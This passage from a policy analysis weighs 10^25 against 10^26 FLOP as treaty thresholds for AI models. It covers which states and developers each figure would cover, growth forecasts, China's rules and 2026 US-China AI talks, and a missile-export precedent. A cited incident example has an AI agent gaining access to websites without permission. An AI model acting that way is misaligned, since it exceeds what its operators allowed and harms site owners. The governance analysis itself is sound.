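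The MIRI draft is the clearest exception to the drift towards 10^25, and MIRI chose its number with a definite purpose of its own. In the bargaining experiments, people who focused on their own target were also less affected by the other side's first offer. Government negotiators will have targets too, but theirs must account for companies at home that already train above 10^24. *A Narrow Path* has four authors, who could say whether they copied 10^25 from the AI Act but might not know whether seeing it there had made 10^21 look unreasonable.

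## Which states gain from 10^25 and which from 10^26

The draft treaties came from people with no national AI industry to protect, but governments do have such industries, and each would work out which of its companies a figure covers before accepting it. Outsiders can attempt the same calculation with estimates from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks how much compute developers use. Its data are fairly informative about who has passed 10^25 FLOP and much less so about 10^26. No government has said publicly what it would gain from either figure, so any account of their interests is an inference from these estimates and from existing law.

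### Who has passed each figure

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list ends in mid-2025. It counts each large training run once, so the many versions that other developers built on Llama 3.1 405B do not add to the total.

| Headquarters | Developers (number of models) | Models above 10^25 | Of these, estimated above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 | 2 |
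| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 | 0 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 | 0 |

The two models above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4's place above 10^26 is doubtful, because Epoch AI calls the estimate speculative and thinks the true value probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI also gives no figure for the model in a later table comparing American and Chinese models.

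Only nine of the 33 models have what Epoch calls high-precision estimates, which mostly come from published details of the model, its data or its hardware. These nine include three of the four Chinese models but only six of the 26 American ones, because Chinese developers publish more about how they train. For many of the others, Epoch estimates compute from test scores, based on how performance relates to compute in models whose compute is known. When Epoch tried this method on models with known totals, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, when the true total was 7.9 × 10^24. Another eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, have no estimate and are on the list because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it cannot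 confidently rule out that they are above it.

Published counts differ by much more than these uncertainties suggest. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch's data to put the number of public models above 10^25 at about 30 in April 2025. A year later, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of 12 "notable" models to an Epoch report. A cumulative count cannot fall, so the smaller one must use a narrower definition or be a mistake. The word "notable" does not explain the difference, because Epoch AI treats any model that cost more than a million dollars to develop as notable, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs far more than that. The 33 models on the longer list come from exactly 12 developers, so someone may have confused developers with models, though this is a guess. The longer list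 is safer to use because it names every model.

The number of developers is closer to what the law regulates, because the duties fall on companies. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

### The missing estimates for 2026

Less public information is available on the training compute of models released after mid-2025. Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models puts xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch labels all three estimates speculative, which means the true value could be up to 30 times higher or lower. GPT-5 could therefore be below the European figure or well above the American one. The comparison has no estimate for GPT-5.2,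 Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though it also reported that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then, six times Grok 4, so the record probably stands because companies disclose less, not because they stopped scaling. The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of Fable, Mythos or GPT-5.5. Industry estimates give Anthropic's Mythos 5 about eight trillion parameters and Fable 5 about five trillion, but nobody outside the company knows how much text they were trained on or what share of their parameters are used for each token. Several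 American models of 2026 are very likely above 10^26 FLOP, but none of them has a public estimate that a negotiator could cite.

Chinese developers still publish enough to make a rough estimate of training compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Only active parameters count in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, so Kimi K3 passed 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for the previous model, so the new one is probably just above 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would have taken 160 trillion tokens, which is implausible.

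ByteDance may become the first Chinese developer to pass the American figure of 10^26 FLOP. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company was training a model with up to ten trillion parameters, though Reuters could not verify this. If the model has ten trillion parameters and the same share are active as in Kimi K3, it would have about 370 billion active parameters and would pass 10^26 FLOP after training on 45 trillion tokens.

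### How quickly the counts will grow

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will be above each line by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast starts with the total compute that the world will devote to AI. One source put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, and the historical data suggested 6.3-fold. The forecast gives the first figure three times the weight of the second, which yields about 4.1-fold. It then assumes that developers will use 40 per cent of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and running finished models.

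Kumar and Manning fitted a trend to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Models ten times as large received, as a group, about 8 to 13 times as much compute, so each tenfold range of size contains a roughly similar number of models. They also had to assume how much of the year's training compute the largest run would take. At most two developers can train at that scale if it takes half, and at most twenty if it takes 5 per cent. That share has varied widely in the past, which is one reason the intervals are so broad.

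Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and reaches similar numbers. Based on investment in the largest training run, it projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 at the beginning of 2027 (10 in the pessimistic scenario, 80 in the optimistic one) and more than 200 by 2030. Steady growth between those dates would bring the total to about 110 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but within their interval.

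Neither forecast divides the models by country, but both bear on which states gain because they imply that the two figures will cover increasingly similar groups of models. In April 2025 there were about fifteen times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26. By the end of 2028 there would be only twice as many. If Qwen3-Max is a fair guide to Chinese developers' largest runs in September 2025, fivefold annual growth would take them to 10^26 about 14 months later. A state that pushes for 10^26 because only American companies are above it might win an advantage that disappears before the treaty enters into force.

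### If the figure is a trigger

By Epoch's published estimates, a reporting trigger at 10^25 FLOP would cover developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, while a trigger at 10^26 would cover only American ones. Although the 10^26 figure came from Washington, it would serve the United States less well than 10^25 if the parties shared their reports. American companies would have to describe their largest models and security measures to an international body while China would have nothing to report, whereas at 10^25 both countries' companies would report. The US Treasury chose 10^25 for a rule meant to reach Chinese companies, and the same reasoning would apply to a treaty.

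The lower threshold would also add little to American companies' obligations, because most of them already have duties at that level in Europe. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies whose models the EU rules cover. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model trained and released only elsewhere, such as in China. A treaty at 10^25 would cover such models, so most of its new paperwork would fall on Chinese companies that sell mainly at home.

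A 10^26 threshold suits China better for now. Whether a Chinese company passes 10^25 depends partly on how it designs its models. Epoch puts Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and its later and more capable GLM-4.6 at 4.4 × 10^24, about an eighth as much. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and the large Qwen3 model of July 2025 are also between 4 and 5 × 10^24. A 10^25 threshold would have covered some Chinese models trained with more compute, but not the efficient ones that made China's developers famous. Chinese negotiators might not mind such a threshold, although models the size of Kimi K3 are likely to cross it.

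France has a clearer interest in the higher threshold. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25, so both are above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one of 10^26. A compromise at the geometric midpoint, about 3.2 × 10^25, would help Mistral almost as much as 10^26 would. Epoch's list has numerical estimates for 25 models. Of the 11 above that midpoint, ten are American, one is Chinese and none is French.

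South Korea is in a similar position but further below 10^25. SK Telecom trained its latest model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), so it would need about 200 billion active parameters to reach 10^25. The Korean model described in *Motif 3* (2026) used 12.5 trillion tokens and would need 133 billion. Kimi K3 has only 104 billion active parameters, and the Korean models probably have fewer. If so, neither trigger would cover them yet, but a trigger at 10^25 could cover their successors.

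Most states have no large AI developer, so they have nothing to lose from a reporting threshold and would learn about more foreign models if it were set at 10^25 rather than 10^26. Poleg, who charts Epoch's data by country, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. But if reports go only to each developer's own government, states without large developers gain little from either figure. They would have more reason to negotiate over who sees the reports than over which threshold triggers them.

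### If the figure is a ceiling

A ceiling at either figure would constrain American companies first. Grok 4, the largest American training run, would have to shrink to a fifth of its known size under a limit of 10^26 FLOP and to a fiftieth under a limit of 10^25. The Chinese model Qwen3-Max would be legal at 10^26 but would have to shrink by a third at 10^25.

A government could judge a ceiling by how much capability it loses or by how its position changes relative to its rivals. On the first measure, every state with a large developer prefers 10^26, because its companies can build bigger models. On the second, China would do better at 10^25. The largest known American run used about 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max. Under a ceiling of 10^26, the best American developers could still use nearly seven times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, until Chinese companies caught up. Under 10^25, the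 leading American and Chinese developers could train at the same scale from the first day. France would also do better at 10^25 on this measure, since Mistral could train at the limit too.

The treatment of existing models could affect who gains more than the choice between 10^25 and 10^26. If a treaty let companies keep using everything they had trained before it began, as MIRI's draft does, xAI could go on selling a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that nobody else could legally match. American companies would lose their future growth but keep their lead, and a lower threshold would make that lead larger and harder to close. The United States would find these terms much easier to accept than other states, which would have good reason to refuse them or to demand that the companies retire or share the models.

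A ceiling on single training runs would also leave most AI compute unrestricted. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 60 to 70 per cent of it goes to experiments and to running models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the compute installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly sixteen to one. On either estimate, American developers could try many more ideas below the ceiling than Chinese developers and serve more customers with the results.

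China's developers have practice in getting a lot out of limited compute. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits them with advances in model design and training that have since become industry standards. Epoch AI describes efficiency as the main resource of companies that lack compute, but adds that a shortage also makes experiments harder to run. A ceiling would therefore shift the competition to efficiency, where Chinese companies are skilled but American ones have more compute for experiments, and it isn't clear who would win.

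A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would probably restrict China's future training runs, although no Chinese company is known to have completed a run above that level. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock of chips at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. All Chinese training and research would need about 128,000 of them, running 80 per cent of the time. At the chip speed in the European Commission's worked example, those 128,000 chips could complete about sixteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. The estimate involves a good deal of admitted guesswork, and Chinese companies divide the chips among themselves and use many of them for experiments. But the total suggests that a large Chinese developer could pass 10^26 if it chose to.

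### The gains state by state

"Documented" in the next table means a law in force or a published Epoch estimate puts the developers on that side of the threshold, even if the estimate is rough. "Inferred" means the entry also depends on assumptions about growth, unpublished model details or the terms of the treaty.

| | Trigger at 10^25 | Trigger at 10^26 | Ceiling at 10^25 | Ceiling at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
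| United States | Seven developers covered, along with foreign rivals (documented) | xAI covered, perhaps Anthropic; no foreign rival (documented) | Largest known run cut fiftyfold (inferred) | Largest known run cut fivefold (inferred) |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu covered (documented) | No developer known to be covered (documented) | Small cut in scale; American lead in scale ends (inferred) | Room for nearly sevenfold growth; American lead in scale narrows (inferred) |
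| EU (Mistral) | Mistral covered, as it is under EU law (documented) | Mistral free of treaty duties but not of EU ones (inferred) | Mistral limited to half its largest known run; level with all rivals (inferred) | Room for almost fivefold growth (inferred) |
| South Korea | Probably no developer covered yet (inferred) | No developer covered for some time (inferred) | Limited room to grow (inferred) | Ample room to grow (inferred) |
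| States with no large developer | No duties; reports on more foreign models if parties share them (inferred) | No duties; reports on fewer models (inferred) | No local firm stopped; weaker models to import (inferred) | The same, with a smaller loss of imported capability (inferred) |

The rows for the United States and China are less certain than the others because one new disclosure could change them, especially under a trigger at 10^26, which ByteDance may soon exceed. No state does best with the same number in every column. A government that expects negotiators to turn a trigger into a ceiling later would have to weigh its interests under both. For France, the same number is best in both cases only if it cares more about Mistral's room to grow than about the size of Mistral's rivals.

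### The advantage of having one's own figure adopted

A state also gains if the treaty adopts a number already in its law. The EU would not have to amend the AI Act to meet a trigger of 10^25, and the companies it regulates already have procedures for notifying the Commission and testing their models. The EU also has an authority to run the system, the AI Office, which can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including the additional duties on the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

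Choosing 10^25 could lead governments to adopt other European rules too. Parties to the treaty would also need a rule for counting compute, and the EU has already published one. If the other governments used it to save time, the EU would have shaped how the treaty measures compute as well as where it sets the threshold.

As far as their own laws are concerned, though, this advantage matters less to the EU than to California. A treaty would probably set a minimum and let states be stricter. In that case the EU's law would comply with either number, since a law that covers every model above 10^25 also covers every model above 10^26. California could keep its threshold only if the treaty chose 10^26. The EU would instead be concerned about competition. Under a treaty at 10^26, Mistral would have duties for models between the two thresholds wherever it trained and sold them in the EU, while a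 foreign company would have duties only for those it offered to Europeans.

American companies would also share in the saving if a treaty used the EU's threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have had to prepare for both the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26, so either figure would be workable for them. The duties attached to the two figures differ, though, and a treaty might copy neither set. A company that has written a public safety framework for California would still have work to do if the treaty required it to let inspectors examine its data centres.

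The Commission's power to change the EU's figure might weaken the EU's position in a negotiation, because other delegations know that the EU could move to 10^26 without a vote on a new law. If the US had a federal figure, its negotiators could say more credibly than the EU's that they were unable to change it.

### Who would argue for 10^26

The US federal government no longer enforces any rule that uses a 10^26 FLOP threshold. California and New York still use the figure, but American states do not negotiate arms-control or technology treaties, and California's law is designed more to follow international standards than to shape them.

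Congress could bring 10^26 back into federal law. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes as essentially a federal version of the Californian and New York laws. If it passed with those laws' definition of a frontier model, American diplomats would have a domestic figure to defend. But the bill's full licensing scheme depends on very large revenue and spending on AI, so the United States might end up promoting a threshold based on money instead. The bill may also fail to pass. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, which covers an earlier draft by the same two members, reports that House Democrats planned to oppose it and Republican leaders were sceptical.

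The large American companies have some reason to support 10^26. OpenAI and Google have fourteen models on Epoch's list, none with an estimate above 10^26, so that threshold would exempt their older and smaller systems. However, their newest models are probably above it, and secrecy matters most for those. These companies therefore gain more from light duties than from a high threshold, and they might prefer 10^25 if it meant their Chinese competitors had to report too.

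Other countries have a stronger case than the United States for the American figure of 10^26. France could use it to free Mistral from the treaty, and France and Germany have already pushed for a higher number in the EU. Bertuzzi reports that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the months after April 2026, which makes a higher figure easier to defend on grounds other than Mistral's interests. China could use 10^26 to keep most of its industry out of the reporting system for another year or two, and cite California's use of it as proof that the number is reasonable. The higher figure would also give South Korea's developers more time to grow.

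The 10^26 figure may be easier to accept because none of these governments wrote it. If China proposed it, Washington would find it awkward to call a Californian threshold extreme. But the United States would see who benefited, and might respond by proposing 10^25, the figure in its own investment rule.

### Whether governments would care about the number

This analysis may give the number too much importance. A government might care far more about whether it can check the other side's compliance, what happens to violators and who may buy advanced chips. The conversations in Washington that Qian recounts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* support this view. People there wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation so that the United States could get further ahead of China and then be able to slow down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody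 had a clear answer. The policies she saw implied that a larger lead was always better.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends verification technology because it would allow agreements between parties that distrust each other. It also calls for a longer American lead, to use as leverage in negotiations. The thresholds it calls for would depend on when automated AI research becomes dangerous, not on the total number of operations. Both sources are by policy researchers, so they show what people near the American government discuss more than what that government would demand from a treaty.

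The objection seems mostly right for a threshold that serves as a trigger. A 10^25 threshold that requires a two-page notification is a smaller burden than a 10^26 threshold that requires on-site inspections. The number still affects how much work verification takes. On Kumar and Manning's median estimates, inspectors would have about 165 models to deal with by the end of 2028 at 10^25, and 81 at 10^26. But a government that disliked 10^25 could accept it in return for lighter duties, and most such governments probably would.

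If the threshold is a ceiling, the number is much harder to concede. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes about a year and a half of scaling, more than twice as long as that lead. The comparison is rough, because the lead is based on test results and the gap on compute, but American officials trying to protect the lead could hardly treat the choice of ceiling as a detail.

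Chip access could change what each country would want in return for accepting either ceiling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply, and trade data that suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A country that pays smugglers' prices would value a legal supply, so Beijing might accept a ceiling it disliked if the United States relaxed its export controls. China would also have more use for a high ceiling if it could buy the chips to reach it. Washington would be giving up its main source of leverage, so it would probably want the lower ceiling or stronger inspections in return.

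## Whether China and other states without a figure would accept one

No Chinese law, regulation or national standard in force appears to use training compute to decide which models it covers. If so, Beijing has no threshold of its own to defend and could more easily trade its consent to an international one for chips or lighter duties. Britain, Japan and India have no figure either, while South Korea has reportedly adopted 10^26. The evidence on what these states would accept comes from their laws, statements by officials and scholars, and the history of missile exports, where China partly accepted a numerical limit that other governments had written.

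### What brings a model under Chinese rules

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. The Measures would therefore cover a start-up's small public chatbot but not a model that a company trained with 10^27 FLOP for its own researchers.

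Chinese regulators already use exact numbers. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published technical requirements that providers use to prepare for the security assessment. A provider has to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and 96 per cent must be acceptable. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must acceptably answer 90 per cent of a sample from it. A draft rule of December 2025 on chatbots with human-like personalities would have required an assessment once a service had one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These numbers measure what a service produces and how many people it reaches, which suits a regulator whose main concern is public information.

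Chinese policy papers come closer to a compute threshold. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024, recommended that China register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but it gave no number and had no legal force. Version 2.0, from September 2025, proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, again without a compute figure. A draft AI law that Zhang Linghan and other Chinese legal scholars published in March 2024 would have placed special duties on foundation models that reached a certain level of compute, parameters or use, but it did not specify the level.

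Chinese officials and scholars have therefore already considered compute as a criterion, and a treaty could supply the missing figure without contradicting any existing rule. Changing when companies must report would probably be harder. Their duties under Chinese rules begin when they offer a service, so Beijing would need a new system for collecting reports on models still in training, whichever number it accepted.

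### Objections in Beijing

Chinese scholars and officials object most clearly to rules that others write for them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone. She also favours exchanges on safety incidents and model testing methods in the essay, which AI Safety China summarises in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her objection would apply more directly to 10^26, which began in an American order, than to the European 10^25. But the US Treasury uses 10^25 to restrict investment in Chinese companies, so Beijing would not see either figure as neutral.

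The Chinese government also wants a different forum, with the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Its delegation said this at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, according to the Chinese account in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), and the Foreign Ministry repeated it in September 2026. Cai likewise argues that AI governance must include the developing countries of the Global South and cannot become a closed club. These objections are to procedure more than to any number, since a UN body could still choose 10^25 or 10^26.

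Beijing might reject a figure more firmly if it saw the figure as part of an effort to hold China back. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development worldwide. He said this would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Two days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) adds that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The reported criticism concerned containment and did not mention a compute threshold. It suggests that China would resist a ceiling paired with tighter chip controls, but it is little evidence of how China would respond to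 a reporting trigger alone.

Monitoring might concern Chinese officials more than the threshold figure. Cai warns against using AI security as a general excuse to treat civilian AI, open-source models and cloud services as security matters. But cloud companies' records are one of the main ways an inspector could check a training run. If her view is common in Beijing, China might accept a threshold that each government applied at home but reject the same threshold if foreign inspectors checked compliance.

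No Chinese official appears to have commented on the history of 10^26, but a negotiator could easily object that the United States was asking China to accept a figure that President Biden introduced and President Trump revoked. American negotiators could reply that Trump revoked a whole policy without disputing the number, and that California and New York still use it. That reply would be somewhat awkward coming from a federal official, because the federal government has no such rule.

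China's skill at efficient training makes its models more likely to stay under a compute threshold, so it is a weaker reason for China to refuse one than it may first seem. The risk for China is that if strong Chinese models kept appearing below the threshold, other parties could demand a lower figure or a correction for efficiency. Inspectors would then have to examine training methods, which Chinese developers might want to protect. This risk is an inference, and many of those developers already publish a good deal about their methods.

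Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese commentators took this as a sign that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing ground. The partnerships make China less dependent on a Western agreement for influence over AI rules, though they would not protect it from an American model that got out of control.

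### What might persuade Beijing

The simplest reason for China to accept a reporting threshold is that few of its companies would have anything to report at 10^25 FLOP, and no known company would at 10^26. This would matter less to a government that expected its developers to scale up quickly, although it might still prefer a familiar figure to a lower one that negotiators chose later.

The 10^25 figure would also be less new to China because European law already applies it to Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, so Chinese developers can't avoid the rules by releasing their weights. They would already need to know their training compute. Beijing could treat a treaty threshold at 10^25 as an extension of paperwork its exporters already face. This too is inference, and Chinese companies'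 compliance with EU rules does not commit their government to the same rules at home.

Proposing a different number could also put China at a disadvantage. Nobody can show that 2 × 10^25 is safer or fairer than 10^25, so China would have to defend any rival figure on the basis of its own interests. It might do better to accept an existing number and bargain over who receives the reports. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, another scholar in AI Safety China's summary, favours this kind of narrow agreement. She calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on testing, terminology and incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she says practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. A shared notification threshold would fit her approach, though her published suggestions do not include one.

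China may consider a good relationship with Washington worth a small concession. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the 2024 talks to earlier climate talks. According to this analysis, China treated them largely as a way to stabilise relations, while the American side focused on national security and managing the technology's risks. If that is still true, Chinese negotiators might accept a light trigger for diplomatic reasons even if they saw little safety value in it.

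The same reasoning would not apply to a ceiling. China's nuclear diplomacy suggests one condition it might set. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, rejected three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia but said China would gladly join if the Americans reduced their arsenal to its level. By the same logic, China could find a ceiling of 10^25 more acceptable than 10^26 if American companies did not keep exclusive use of their larger existing models.

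### The talks of 2026

These arguments remain untested because the two governments have not publicly discussed a figure. After Geneva, they agreed in late 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI for more than a year. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks. The official notice, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no agenda. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

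Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, set up the dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports a statement by China's Commerce Ministry that they had already held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI. Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, and the two governments then published short texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both texts provide for a dialogue, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither contains a compute figure.

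The United States and China used different names for the technology. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and announced that both leaders had agreed to the term. China's text used "AI". Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* recounts that the Foreign Ministry expressed respect for the American wording while China kept its own. Two governments can hold a dialogue while using different names, but they could not easily run a treaty with two thresholds unless each party applied its own figure and the others accepted the result.

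According to the same article, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo on 28 September that a channel limited to safety incidents was closer to the American approach than to the broad, multilateral system China had promoted. Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly. China can evidently take part in a narrow bilateral arrangement without giving up its demand for a broad multilateral one, which leaves some room for a bilateral threshold.

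The clearer refusals came from Washington. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would not share its technology while it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump also admitted that he and Xi had spent little time on AI, most of it on his new name for the technology, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. A proposal for a common compute threshold might therefore fail in the United States before China had to respond to it.

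In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgment in command. The passages of the speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) contain no compute figure. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that the speech left unclear whether the incident channel was working yet.

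Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The public record of a principle both leaders seem to support therefore depends on one participant's description, and a numerical threshold would need a much firmer basis.

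Trump's position after Shenzhen was unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. On the same trip, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies. A treaty that set a common reporting threshold and left enforcement to governments might be compatible with that position, but one with international inspectors would not be.

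The incident channel also needs a threshold, but for how serious an incident must be. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. His example is an AI agent that gains access to websites without permission. Officials could identify such an incident without knowing how much compute went into the agent. 10^25 or 10^26 is more likely to come up in the exchange on testing "advanced models", because the two sides would need some way to decide which models to discuss.

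The choice of negotiators may make it easier to link the figure to trade issues. China's Foreign Ministry and the American National Security Council and State Department led the 2024 talks, whereas He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are the two countries' lead trade negotiators and can bargain over a threshold together with tariffs, rare earths and chips. Bessent also runs the Treasury, whose investment rule contains 10^25. Bessent might not propose that figure, but his officials could take it from their own rule.

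### How China came to accept a missile limit

China has previously accepted a numerical threshold set by a group it did not belong to. In April 1987 the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members agreed to refuse almost all exports of complete missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a simple early nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres was about the shortest distance that mattered strategically in a compact region. Both figures were rounded, but the reasons for them were clearer than any given for 10^25 or 10^26.

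China was a significant missile exporter and had no part in choosing the limits. The United States obtained its promises one at a time, and each promise followed penalties that Washington could remove:

| Date | What China gained | What China promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | An end to US sanctions that had restricted sales of satellites and fast computers | To observe the regime's guidelines, first orally and then in writing | New US sanctions in 1993, over missile technology sent to Pakistan |
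| October 1994 | An end to the 1993 sanctions | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km | Further US accusations of help with components and production |
| November 2000 | A waiver of sanctions for past transfers, and renewed processing of licences for satellite launches | Not to help other countries develop missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and to publish export controls | US sanctions on a Chinese company in 2001; a Chinese control list in 2002 |

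The phrase "inherently capable" settled a dispute over measurement. China advertised its M-11 missile as carrying 800 kilograms about 280 kilometres, just under the 300-kilometre line. With a payload of 500 kilograms, the same missile would exceed 300 kilometres. The first promise could be read as allowing the M-11, and the 1994 statement ruled out that reading. A compute threshold without a rule for counting compute would be open to similar disputes.

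China complied only partly. American officials continued to accuse its companies of supplying parts, materials and know-how, and as late as October 2023 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. The limits seem to have had more effect on sales of complete missiles, though the evidence for this is disputed. Newsweek reported in 2014 that China had sold Saudi Arabia DF-21 missiles in 2007, and their range is far beyond 300 kilometres. Complete missiles are easier to see than components. By analogy, a large training run in a known data centre would be a better subject for an agreement than the many smaller steps that can improve a finished model.

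The case shows that China will use a rival's number when the terms are good. Its officials did not demand a different range or a Chinese unit of measurement, and they eventually wrote a similar list into Chinese regulations. But the prominence of the number probably had little to do with their consent, because Washington attached rewards and penalties to it. Having an existing figure mainly meant that the two sides did not have to argue about where to set the threshold.

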